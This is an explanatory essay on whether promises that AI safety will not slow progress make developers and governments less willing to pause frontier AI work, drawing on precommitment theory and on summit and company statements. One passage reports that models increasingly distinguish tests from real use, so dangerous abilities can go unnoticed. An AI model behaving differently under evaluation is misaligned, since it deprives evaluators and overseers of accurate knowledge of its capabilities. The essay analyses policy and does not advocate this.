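# Does promising that AI safety will not slow progress make developers less willing to pause?

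## What is promised, and what pausing would mean

A no-slowdown promise is a public assurance that safety measures or rules will not delay the development or release of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments give such assurances when they propose rules for AI, and companies give them when they describe their own precautions. These promises are attractive because people who would resist a safeguard that causes delay may accept one that doesn't. But some safety problems take time to fix, and a company or minister who has promised no delay may find it harder to stop work when such a problem turns up. The promise could also make a pause more likely, since a company may adopt a test because it expects no delay, and the result may then persuade its managers to wait.

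The question mostly concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. How companies build these models helps explain what a pause would involve.

### How developers build a frontier model, and where they can stop

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the model this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good outputs, testing it between rounds until it meets their specification. They then add other software, such as content filters and a chat interface.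 Finally, they deploy the model internally (to the company's own staff) or externally (to customers), and monitor and update it afterwards.

Some of the tests measure how useful the model is, and others check for dangerous abilities, such as whether it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

A developer can stop at any stage of this process. It can delay pre-training or stop a run partway through. It can finish a model but wait before letting its own researchers use it. Anthropic, for example, has announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model in research on more capable successors (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). A developer can also use a model internally without selling it. A stop is still possible after release; according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5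 went offline for several weeks because of export controls.

These stops differ in what they prevent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, on post-training and on inference, which means running a finished model. Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Only withholding a model from release also leaves some risks, because thieves can still steal its weights and employees can still misuse it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* cites both risks in criticizing the practice of testing models only before release.

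Where a developer has to stop depends on which safeguard is missing. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR in 2023, explains this using biological weapons. If a developer cannot prevent users from getting help with a weapon, it has to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it has to secure them as best it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. The second restriction applies much earlier in the company's work, before a model is built.

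### Pause, delay and pacing

A *pause* is a stop to training or deploying more capable models until a stated condition holds. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as ITPro reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Its condition was a date, so the pause would end whether or not anyone had solved the problem. METR's version, from the same year, would end when protective measures were adequate, and METR thought it might have to be indefinite for some extreme capabilities.

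A *delay* postpones one training run or release while other work continues. In 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no security incident had forced the decision.

*Pacing* means limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power away from capabilities research. In their illustration, that research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Training continues with less computing power. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent from January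 2027 would delay the start of runaway AI research by AI systems by about a year.

"Pacing" took on this sense in 2026, amid that year's calls to slow down, and its meaning is still unsettled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, counts a mandatory temporary pause as the simplest of four ways to pace. Amodei's narrower usage is more useful because it allows for people who, like Amodei, favour pacing but reject a pause.

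Willingness to pause is how readily a company, a government or the public accepts a pause or a delay when evidence of danger appears. It comes in degrees. A company that delays one training run by six weeks has shown that it will accept a delay of that length, but has given little evidence of whether it would stop training altogether for as long as a problem lasted.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

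Companies have published *safety frameworks*, policies that set out how they would assess and limit severe risks from their frontier models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

Many frameworks are built around *if-then commitments*, which are pledges that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the *capability threshold*, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A model reaches the threshold in his example if it can advise a malicious person so well that this person has a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically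 damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can.

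Tests cannot locate a threshold exactly, so a careful commitment includes a buffer by taking effect when the model seems near the threshold. A company may also fear that it will stop while a careless rival carries on. For that case, the Carnegie Endowment primer allows an *escape clause*, which lets a company set its commitment aside, usually because a competitor has made no such commitment.

Much of the appeal of the device is that it postpones the quarrel over cost. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can sign up to it, and so can people who expect them never, since the second group foresees little beyond the expense of running tests. For as long as no model comes near the threshold, an if-then commitment and a no-slowdown promise sit comfortably together. They part company when a model gets there and the safeguards are not ready. (Anthropic made a commitment to pause on such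 terms and withdrew it in 2026.)

### Three things the promise can mean

"Safety will not slow us down" is an ambiguous sentence. A speaker may have in mind any of the following:

- **A factual claim about one measure.** "This test costs no time." Anybody with access to the schedule can check it.
- **A rule of selection.** "We will adopt only measures that cost no time." This is a policy, so the speaker can keep it or break it, but it is neither true nor false.
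- **A general claim.** "Safety and speed never conflict." One counterexample refutes it.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March. Its staff tested the model for dangerous abilities on spare machines during the last post-training, so the test caused no delay. They found that the model can help a novice obtain a weapon. Engineers know how to build a monitoring system that would reliably catch such requests, but they need four months, until 1 July.

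The company can now wait until July, release the model in March without the safeguard, or compromise by opening it in March to a few vetted customers. It cannot give everyone a safeguarded model in March. The factual claim about the test is still true, but the general claim is false. A company that strictly follows the rule of selection will run the test, then either reject the safeguard that the test showed to be necessary or add it in July to a model the public has been using since March.

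If the model is ready at time *M* and the safeguard at time *S*, the wait is *S* − *M* when that number is positive, and otherwise zero. A defender of the general claim can fairly point out that the wait would have been zero had the engineers started in November. This is a good argument for planning ahead, and the Carnegie Endowment primer expects such planning to be one benefit of if-then commitments. But the argument only works for needs that a company can foresee. Bengio and colleagues warn that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and METR thought that the most extreme ones might require advances in basic science, whose timing nobody can predict. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, states the basic case as "Safety progress takes time" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

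A second defence is that a disaster in April would delay the company by far more than four months. That may be true, but "speed" then means progress over several years, and somebody still has to agree in March to delay the release until July.

The general claim implies that no one could ever need to make such a decision, and the rule of selection forbids it. The factual claim about one measure allows it. A company can truthfully announce that its test adds no delay and then halt the release a day later without contradicting itself. Qualified wordings also allow for such a decision. Karnofsky describes the aim of preparing for risks "without unnecessarily slowing" new technology, which implies that some slowing may be necessary.

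### The causal claim, and what would bear on it

The claim is that promising AI safety will not slow progress makes a company, government or public less willing to pause later than it would have been without the promise, given the same evidence of danger. Nobody observes what the same company, government or public would have done without the promise.

The claim would gain support if, of two otherwise similar developers, the one that had made the promise resisted a pause for longer. Minutes or testimony in which managers gave the promise as their reason for rejecting a delay would be more direct evidence. The best evidence would be an experiment that randomly assigned people to make or hear such a promise and found that this made them less willing to support a pause.

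The claim would be weaker if developers had promised and then delayed anyway, despite a real sacrifice and without much agonising, or if developers who never promised had been just as reluctant to pause. It would be weaker still if promises had helped to bring in tests that later led to a delay, because promising would then have made a pause more likely.

Much of the evidence that seems relevant is weak. A company that made the promise and has never paused may never have found evidence that called for a pause. Outsiders also lack records. They notice a late release, but they know little about models that companies use only internally, a gap that Bengio and colleagues single out, and they won't learn that a training run started six weeks late unless someone mentions it.

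### Other reasons for not pausing

People in the industry say competition makes it hard to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the same problem, in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If competition is what makes developers reluctant to pause, a company that never made the promise should be equally reluctant, and should become more willing once its rivals face the same rule. Competition may also lead companies to make the promise. A company in a close race has reason both to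 reassure its investors and to keep going, so the promise and the refusal to pause would occur together without either causing the other.

Developers may also refuse to pause because they sincerely believe that pausing does harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. They disagree about the consequences of a pause, and that disagreement need not involve any promise about progress.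 Amodei's view has also changed with the expected value of extra time. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This change is consistent with a sincere judgment. Still, the head of an AI company has an interest in concluding that AI companies should carry on, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that conclusion is sincere or merely convenient.

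A third possibility is that the evidence of danger is uncertain. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. Tests can also overstate danger, since a model may pass a test of dangerous knowledge by reciting text from its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers added safeguards and released the models. A manager in that position may decline to pause because the case for pausing looks weak, and would pause if it were strong, regardless of any promise that safety will not slow progress.

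The last rival explanation is reverse causation, in which those already unwilling to pause choose to make the promise. A company whose managers have privately decided never to stop loses nothing by announcing that safety will not slow progress, while one that expects to stop some day has reason to word its assurances more carefully. The promise would then be a useful sign of unwillingness but not a cause of it, and persuading the company to drop the promise would not make it more willing to pause. No record of who promised and who paused, however long, can distinguish between the two explanations. Better evidence would come from people who did not choose the promise that binds them, such as a minister who inherits it from a predecessor or a volunteer to whom an experimenter has assigned it.

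## How a promise of no delay could affect a later decision to pause

A no-slowdown promise could make a developer less willing to pause because breaking it would damage the developer's reputation. The promise could also lead the developer to reject safety measures that take time, give the staff who assess a model a reason not to report that it has crossed a threshold, or leave nobody prepared for a pause. It could also have the opposite effect, by persuading a company to adopt a safety framework that later requires a delay.

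### A rule for deciding whether to delay

Imagine managers who can put a price on everything. They delay a release if

(reduction in probability of harm × size of harm) > (weeks × weekly cost) + cost of breaking the promise.

Suppose a company delays a release when the expected harm that the delay prevents is greater than the cost of the delay. The numbers in this example are invented. A model could cause a $40 billion disaster, and waiting six weeks for a safeguard would cut the probability of that disaster by half a percentage point. The delay would prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × $40 billion = $200 million. Each week would cost $20 million in lost sales and idle staff, or $120 million in total, so the company delays. Now suppose the chief executive has promised that safety will never hold up a release, and that breaking this promise would cost another $100 million in lost investment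 and credibility. The delay would now cost $220 million, which is more than the expected loss it would prevent, so the company releases the model on time.

The promise changes this decision only because the expected benefit of delay is between 120 and 220. If it were below 120, the company would release the model even without the promise, and if it were above 220, the company would delay despite the promise. With a possible loss of 40,000, this range corresponds to a delay that cuts the probability of disaster by 0.3 to 0.55 percentage points. The effect should therefore show up in cases of moderate danger, but probably not in obvious emergencies.

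A fixed cost also makes a bigger proportional difference to short delays. The extra 100 raises the cost of a six-week delay by 83 per cent, but the cost of a year's delay by less than 10 per cent. If investors punish a company equally for breaking its promise however long the delay, the promise mostly discourages the short delays that managers would otherwise accept most readily.

The rule generously assumes that a company counts all the harm from a disaster, even though most of it would probably fall on other people. If a company counted only its own share, say a tenth, the benefit of delaying would be 20 instead of 200, and the company would release the model with or without a promise.

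### Where the cost of breaking a promise comes from

A chief executive who has promised not to delay can still delay, so the figure of 100 needs explaining. The theory of *precommitment*, or binding oneself in advance, deals with this problem.

One reason to bind oneself is to gain something from another person. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described this tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The forfeit works like the 100 in the rule above, by changing what the buyer will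 later want to do.

People also bind themselves against their own later weakness. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the political theorist Jon Elster built an account of self-binding around this story. As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek explains Elster's definition, a person commits herself by acting now in a way that leaves her fewer options later. Merely announcing a plan does not meet this strict definition, because every option is still open. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, lists a broader set of devices. People can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. A public promise belongs with the devices that attach a penalty to an option.

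A no-slowdown promise resembles Schelling's bet more than Ulysses' ropes. Ulysses expected to want something foolish, whereas a company that promises never to delay gives up an option it may later want for good reasons, in return for investment or lighter regulation now. The promise may also mostly constrain people other than the person who makes it. Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. Similarly, a chief executive's promise to investors may mainly bind the safety staff, who will have to ask for an exception to it.

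How much a developer would lose by breaking its promise depends on who heard it. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, James Fearon (1994) modelled leaders who face *audience costs* when they back down in an international crisis. These costs rise as the public confrontation goes on. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) examines one proposed reason for them, that the public values consistency between what its leaders say and do.

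Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, applied the idea to central banks. The theory holds that a commitment has force only if an audience can and will punish people who break it. Lohmann contrasts a couple who say yes in church before their relatives with a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him. The man and woman at dinner can easily disagree later about what anyone promised.

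Audiences also differ in what they will forgive. Voters can remove a government, but few of them follow the details closely enough to recognise a good excuse for a broken promise. Specialists can, though they often have less power to punish. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed the monetary target it announced each year and explained why to an expert audience, and Lohmann reports that its reputation did not suffer. A developer that showed its investors alarming test results might likewise face a penalty of 10 for breaking its promise, instead of 100. But it would have to share those results, and a developer that has found a route to a biological weapon or a hole in its own security has good reason to keep the details private.

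There are other reasons to think breaking the promise would do a developer little harm. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a researcher's post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, reports that domestic audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well the leader manages the nation's reputation, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs. If investors think the same way, a well-explained delay could even raise their opinion of management, which would make the last term in the rule negative.

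### Why a promise that one can revise binds weakly

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why people disbelieve some announcements. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and says it will build no levees there. People know that once houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. The original plan was the best one available, but everybody could see that the government would have no reason to stick to it once the houses were built. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are slow to change and simple enough that people notice any departure from them. They suggest, for example, that new economic rules from Congress take effect only after two years.

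A chief executive's assurance in an interview has no such protection, because the executive can revise it in another interview. It often fails to meet Schelling's conditions as well. Someone who stakes a reputation on a position needs an audience that knows both the position and the outcome, and any visible loophole, such as the word "unnecessarily", weakens the commitment. Outsiders often can't see the outcome. If a company postpones a training run that they didn't know about, it breaks its promise without harming its reputation.

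Reputation can still partly replace a formal rule. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) models a policymaker who deals repeatedly with the same people and ends up between following the ideal rule and doing whatever suits the moment. The less the policymaker values the future, the further the result moves from the rule. Companies that expect the next year to decide their race should therefore care less about a reputation for keeping promises of any kind.

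A promise can also be designed to bind more or less firmly. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that policymakers face a larger penalty for abandoning a stronger exchange rate commitment, which is a key reason they hold back from strong ones. Lohmann, in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), describes a government that appoints a central banker who is strict about inflation but can dismiss that banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker gives way when the shock is extreme. Similarly, a promise with a moderate penalty for breaking it would stop a company from delaying over a modest risk, but not over a huge one.

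Pledges to pause are as weak as any other promise a company can revise. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". If that is right, a promise *not* to pause is just as weak, and people who dismiss the pledge can't consistently call the promise a serious obstacle on grounds of reputation alone. However, a promise not to pause needs much less binding force than a pledge to pause, because competition already pushes a company to carry on.

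*Ulysses Rebound*, a York University thesis, argues that whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. Listeners may make plans based on a remark the speaker meant loosely, and then hold the speaker to it as a promise.

### How the promise could prevent a delay without anyone breaking it

Concern for reputation can affect the decision only when managers consider a delay and see that it would break their promise. The promise could also influence the decision before it reaches the managers.

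A promise of no delay can affect which safety measures a company chooses. Suppose a company can check a model with an automated quiz that takes an hour, or with a three-week trial in which novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help. A company that accepts only measures that add no delay will run the quiz. If the quiz misses what the trial would have found, managers may think that a delay would cut the probability of disaster by 0.002, when the true figure is 0.005. They then estimate the benefit of delay at 0.002 × 40,000 = 80, which is less than its cost of 120, although the true benefit is 200. They release the model and believe that they have weighed the matter properly. Their reputation doesn't suffer, because they never saw a reason to break the promise.

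A company can consider the cost of safety measures without rejecting every measure that causes delay. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic, argues for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He fears that measures with a huge cost and a modest benefit would divert safety staff from better work, tempt people to follow the letter of a rule but not its purpose, and provoke a backlash against safety in general. A company that follows this advice would still accept a two-week measure that costs 40 and prevents an expected loss of 150, while a company that insists on no delay would reject it. The public may make a similar mistake if hearing about a painless measure reduces support for a costly one, an effect known as crowding out.

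A promise of no delay could also influence the assessors who decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They usually have to decide on ambiguous evidence. Karnofsky describes a "potentially vast gap" between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show convincingly that it is high. An honest assessor in that gap could defend a range of answers. If one of them would force the chief executive to break a public promise, the assessor has a reason to prefer another, and colleagues have a reason to ask for one more test. Without lying, an assessor could lower an estimate from 0.005 to 0.0025, which would halve the apparent benefit of delay to 100, again below the cost of 120.

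Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's own risk assessment seemed subject to "distortive pressure" as the company prepared for the next level of its framework. That level would probably have required it to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict its models so tightly that the effect was similar. This pressure came from a pledge to stop, so it isn't direct evidence about promises not to. It does suggest that assessments become less reliable whenever one answer would be very damaging to the company. Assessors are in the most difficult position at a company that has made both an if-then commitment to pause and a no-slowdown promise, because managers can keep both only if the assessors report that the model has not crossed the threshold.

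Schelling's essay helps to explain why vague thresholds make this worse. When someone threatens to punish an act beyond a certain limit but defines the limit loosely, both sides will want to avoid the punishment and will tend to agree that nobody has reached the limit. He recommends tying consequences to visible acts and dividing a large penalty into small ones. A framework that required one extra week of work for each missing safeguard would give assessors less reason to avoid reporting one than a framework that required the company to stop altogether.

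The promise could also leave a company unprepared to pause. Managers who expect never to stop have no reason to work out how they would do it. They sign contracts that fix the date of the next model, rent computing power that they cannot lend to anyone else, and give customers no fallback. As with building on a flood plain, commitments made in the expectation that work will continue become the reason to continue it. In the example, suppose that poor preparation raises the weekly cost of a delay from 20 to 35. Six weeks now cost 210, which is more than the benefit of 200, so the company carries on even if breaking the promise costs nothing. If the weekly cost stays at 20 but nobody has started on the safeguard, so that it takes eleven weeks instead of six, the delay costs 220, which is also more than the benefit.

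Even if each of these effects is small, together they can change the decision. Suppose assessors lower the estimate from 0.005 to 0.0045, poor preparation raises the weekly cost from 20 to 24, and breaking the promise costs 40. The company would still be willing to delay with any one or two of these changes. With all three, the benefit of delaying is 180 and the cost is 144 + 40 = 184, so the company releases the model. An investigator who studied each influence separately might conclude that none of them mattered.

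### How the promise could lead to more delays

The promise could instead make a pause more likely by helping to persuade a company to adopt a safety framework. Its managers might refuse a policy that they expect to slow them down, but accept the same policy after an assurance that it probably won't. The company then has regular tests and a written plan for what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. If a later test gives an alarming result, the people who want a delay can point to a document that their managers have already approved.

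Suppose that, without the promise, 20 per cent of companies would adopt such a framework, and half of the adopters would delay when the framework called for it. Assume that companies without a framework never delay. The overall chance of a delay is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 per cent. Now suppose that the promise raises adoption to 80 per cent but makes adopters more reluctant, so that only 30 per cent of them delay. The overall chance is then 0.80 × 0.30, or 24 per cent. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show that a promise can make adopters less willing to delay and still produce more delays overall. With adoption at 80 per cent, the promise lowers the overall chance of a delay only if fewer than 12.5 per cent of adopters delay, since 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10.

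The result depends heavily on how many companies would have adopted a framework anyway. If that figure were 60 per cent instead of 20, the chance of a delay without the promise would be 30 per cent, and the promise would reduce it to 24. At 48 per cent, the promise would not change the chance of a delay. This matters because the law now requires some companies to have a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that California requires large developers to publish one, and that the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to maintain one. Where a company must have a framework, a promise of no delay can no longer persuade it to adopt one, though the promise might have helped to get the law passed or might help to get a stricter framework adopted.

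Two other assumptions in the calculation favour the promise. The first is that companies without a framework never delay. If 10 per cent of them did, the promise would do net harm once the share of adopters who delay fell below 20 per cent, rather than 12.5 per cent. The second is that all delays count equally, however long they last. If adopters who delay would wait six weeks without the promise but only two weeks with it, the average delay per company would fall from 0.6 weeks to 0.48, even though delays would be more than twice as common.

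Karnofsky has made a related argument for if-then commitments. The discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier essay on the possibility that these commitments could attract "a much broader consensus around conditional pausing" than around an immediate pause. The hope was that this consensus would lead to regulation. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that companies would work harder on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of their own standards. This argument depends on the pause being conditional, not on a promise that safety won't slow progress, but such a promise could help win over doubters.

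Schelling's account of trust offers some further support. Two parties who distrust each other can start with small bargains that risk little, and each can learn from these that the other values good faith. A regulator and a developer might start with a test that takes no time and move on to one that takes a month. This works only if both sides understand that harder tests will follow the easy one. A developer that accepted the easy test because the regulator promised nothing more demanding would follow could fairly object to the month-long test.

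### What would tell the mechanisms apart

If companies hesitate to pause because breaking a promise could damage their reputation, a public promise should have more effect than the same words in an internal memo. Companies should become reluctant to postpone announced releases but remain willing to postpone training runs that outsiders don't know about. They should also delay more readily when their audience can judge their reasons, and a new chief executive who never made the promise should find it easier to delay than the predecessor who did.

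If the promise led a company to screen out slow safety measures, the evidence would appear before any decision about pausing, in the list of measures it considered and rejected. The company would have rejected slow measures even when they were inexpensive and useful for safety. If an outside body imposed a slow test anyway, managers would respond to its results as readily as managers at companies that had made no such promise, because the promise would have affected only which tests the company chose to run.

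Ordinary uncertainty leads assessors to overestimate some models and underestimate others, but pressure should push their errors in one direction, producing a cluster of results just short of the threshold. Outside assessors with nothing at stake would report crossings more often on the same evidence. Zhu uses similar reasoning to study how developers disclose changes to their frameworks. If specialists simply overlook changes made by other departments, the kind of change should not affect how often it is omitted. If a company's public account has drifted from its practice (decoupling), unfavourable changes should go unmentioned more often. Zhu found that 70 per cent of weakened or removed commitments went without a clear mention, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones.

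A company that is reluctant to pause only because it is unprepared will probably stay reluctant after it withdraws the promise, until it has renegotiated its contracts and written a plan for stopping. Its managers might agree that they ought to pause, then find that a pause would take weeks to arrange. Rehearsing a pause should make them more willing to stop, but it would not change the willingness of managers who were worried about their reputation.

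Supporting the adoption argument requires evidence from companies that refused a framework, accepted one after being assured that it would not slow them down, and later delayed because of a test it required. Simply counting delays could mislead, because a company that adopts a framework early may also start work on its safeguards early and have them ready on time. It may then delay less often than its rivals while being more willing to delay. To measure that willingness, an investigator would have to look at cases in which a model was ready before its safeguards were.

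## Public statements that safety need not slow AI

The explicit promise that safety will not slow AI comes mostly from think tanks and business leaders. Governments rarely make it outright. They more often mention safety and innovation in the same sentence without saying what should happen when the two conflict. American federal policy is based on nearly the opposite belief, that safety rules do slow AI and that the country should therefore have few of them.

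### What governments agreed between 2023 and 2026

Ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote in 2023 that promoting advanced AI "requires appropriate guardrails". On 30 October that year, the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) cited both the technology's "innovative opportunities" and "the need to manage risks". Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, borrowing the British hosts' label for their own policy.

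These statements stop short of promising that safety will not slow AI. The Bletchley wording asks countries to maximise the benefits of AI while taking account of its risks, so a minister who signed it could later support a six-month delay and argue that the danger made the delay proportionate. The UK government, which hosted the summit, went further in its one-line summary in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describing an effort to unlock the benefits of AI "by ensuring it remains safe". This presents safety as the way to obtain the benefits, which comes close to claiming that safety and speed never conflict, although a country could still ensure that AI remains safe by waiting.

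Governments linked the two aims more closely at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The next day, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (UK government, 2024), ministers agreed to advance safety "while also supporting AI innovation and inclusivity". Inter-related goals can still compete, and neither text gives a rule for choosing between them.

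In 2025 governments shifted their emphasis from AI's risks to its opportunities. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes this change. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". The leaders did call trust "essential" as more firms adopt AI, mainly because small businesses have to reassure their customers (G7, 2025). A year later, at Evian, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asked finance ministers to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier models, but gave no assurance that AI progress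 would or would not be slowed.

Kraus names the Trump administration as a major cause of the shift, but says it began earlier. France had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose such rules. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. If that explains France's reversal, competition produced both the softer language and the reluctance to regulate, and the language need not have caused the reluctance.

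### American federal policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with a pillar called "Accelerate AI Innovation". Kraus quotes its warning that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In December, President Trump ordered officials to seek "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025). He issued another order, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to lead the world "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation". The administration added that nothing in the order authorises requiring a licence or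 clearance to develop or release a model.

These texts call for adopting the measures that burden developers least. Officials who call the burden "minimal" concede that safety measures impose some burden, and the word "unnecessary" leaves room for regulation that the administration considers necessary. Vance said more bluntly in Paris that restricting AI development would mean "paralyzing" a very promising technology.

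A minister who thinks that safety always slows AI and one who thinks that it never does can end up with the same policy. If a safeguard takes four months, the first will reject it as too slow, and the second has a reason to look for another because they have said publicly that safety doesn't slow AI. Both will accept a quick test, so we cannot tell which belief guided a government from the measures it adopted.

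The June order also asks developers to give federal agencies access to certain frontier models 30 days in advance, which could make them wait. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR expected some people to object to the length of that period. Any delay depends on the developer's schedule. A company that needs another 30 days for its own final tests loses no time if it shares the model when those tests begin, while one that needs only 21 would have to wait nine more days. But the review is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the wait can decline the review.

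### What the companies say

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact named after the administration's new term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and it mentions possible future laws. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

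The clearest company statement of the norm came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who was sitting beside Trump. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," Huang said. "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, safety helps innovation by producing trust. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it would lose sales if they trained fewer models, and it would seldom have to decide whether to hold back a frontier model of its own.

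Several of the people who make such decisions have supported slower development. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. He signed the accord that month but described it to reporters as only "a start". According to *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had also expressed support for slowing frontier development. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, listed Microsoft among the companies raising alarms about safety. Meta also signed the accord, which commits it to the audits but not to any view about speed.

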